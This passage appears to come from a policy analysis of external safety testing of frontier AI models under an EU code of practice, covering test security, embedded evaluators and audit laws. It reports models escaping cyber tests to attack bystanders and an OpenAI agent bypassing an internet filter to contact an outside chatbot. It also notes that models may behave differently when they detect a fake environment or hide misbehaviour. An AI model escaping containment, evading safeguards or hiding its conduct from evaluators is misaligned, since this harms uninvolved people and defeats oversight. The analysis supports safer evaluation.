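In these incidents, the models attacked people who had nothing to do with the test, whereas providers in early 2025 had worried about leaked secrets and stolen weights. Appendix 3.5 calls for "appropriate" information security but does not specify how to stop a model from getting out of the test. An evaluator could comply by carefully guarding its passwords and files.

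### Does outside testing add risk?

Every additional test of hacking ability adds another chance of a mistake, particularly if the evaluator uses a version of the model with few safeguards. Suppose a provider runs four cyber tests, each with a 1% chance that the model escapes, and external evaluators run four more on less secure systems, each with a 3% chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 4% with the provider's tests alone (1 − 0.99⁴) and 15% with all eight (1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.97⁴).

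In the same invented example, if common standards cut the external evaluators' risk to 1% per test, the overall risk would fall to just under 8%. That is still twice the risk of relying on the provider alone, so supporters of outside testing have to argue that its findings are worth the added risk. That argument is plausible for a model that millions of people will use, but less so for a small update.

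The incidents don't show that outsiders are generally less careful than providers. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's own training runs got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Banning external evaluators would not have prevented that. Meta's explanation also deserves some caution because Meta has an interest in blaming its partner. Even if the partner made the mistake, Meta chose the partner and supplied the model.

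The evidence therefore supports common security standards more strongly than it supports fewer outside tests. Such standards could require evaluators to block internet access by default, have someone monitoring who can stop the test, and tell the provider immediately if the model reaches a real system. They should also apply to providers' internal tests. OpenAI has announced a review of its own arrangements with testers, but an evaluator that works for several companies would be better off if they all used the same rules.

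In a plan of 7 July, the European Commission (2026) announced that two EU bodies would create a secure platform, with simulated environments, for testing AI in cybersecurity. The platform might help external evaluators, but it is meant for organisations in critical sectors that want to use AI safely. Evaluators would need permission to use it, and it would have to be secure enough for unreleased models.

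Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Evaluators can't see what a model would do on the internet if it has no access, and the model may behave differently if it detects that the environment is fake. AISI had this problem when it simulated the internet for GPT-6 Astra. If a standard made every test perfectly safe, evaluators might learn little about loss of control.

Anthropic's suspension also exposed a gap in the Code. Neither exception in Appendix 3.5 covers a signatory that stops outside tests because they are dangerous. To release a more capable model during the pause, such a company would have to resume external cyber evaluations first or depart from the Code. Delaying the release would be the cautious choice, but a company under competitive pressure might be tempted to argue that nobody was qualified to test its model securely.

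### Evaluators inside the company

Another way to reduce the number of test environments is to have outside evaluators work inside the AI company. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

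Embedded evaluators could see much more than a team that gets an almost finished model for three days. They could follow a model through training, examine how the company uses it internally, and check whether staff act on bad results. This would fill a gap in the Code, which doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. Embedded evaluators could also get the deep access that METR thought necessary to recognise a model that hides its misbehaviour.

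An evaluator who works in the provider's offices, on its computers and with its permission may become operationally dependent on it, which the Code doesn't allow. A good agreement would let evaluators publish their conclusions, contact the AI Office directly and stay for a fixed period, so that the provider could not remove them after an unwelcome finding. Without such terms, it is hard to tell from the pledges how independent the evaluators will be.

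No findings by evaluators embedded under these pledges appear to be public yet. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a more modest accord at the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and does not require an auditor to test models.

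An Illinois law will require annual audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This duty is firmer than the one in Appendix 3.5 because developers can't avoid it by declining to sign a code. But the audits happen once a year, while the Code ties external evaluation to a model's release. If a company passes its audit in January and releases a much more capable model in March, it might not face another audit for ten months. A signatory of the Code should have had outsiders test that model before releasing it.
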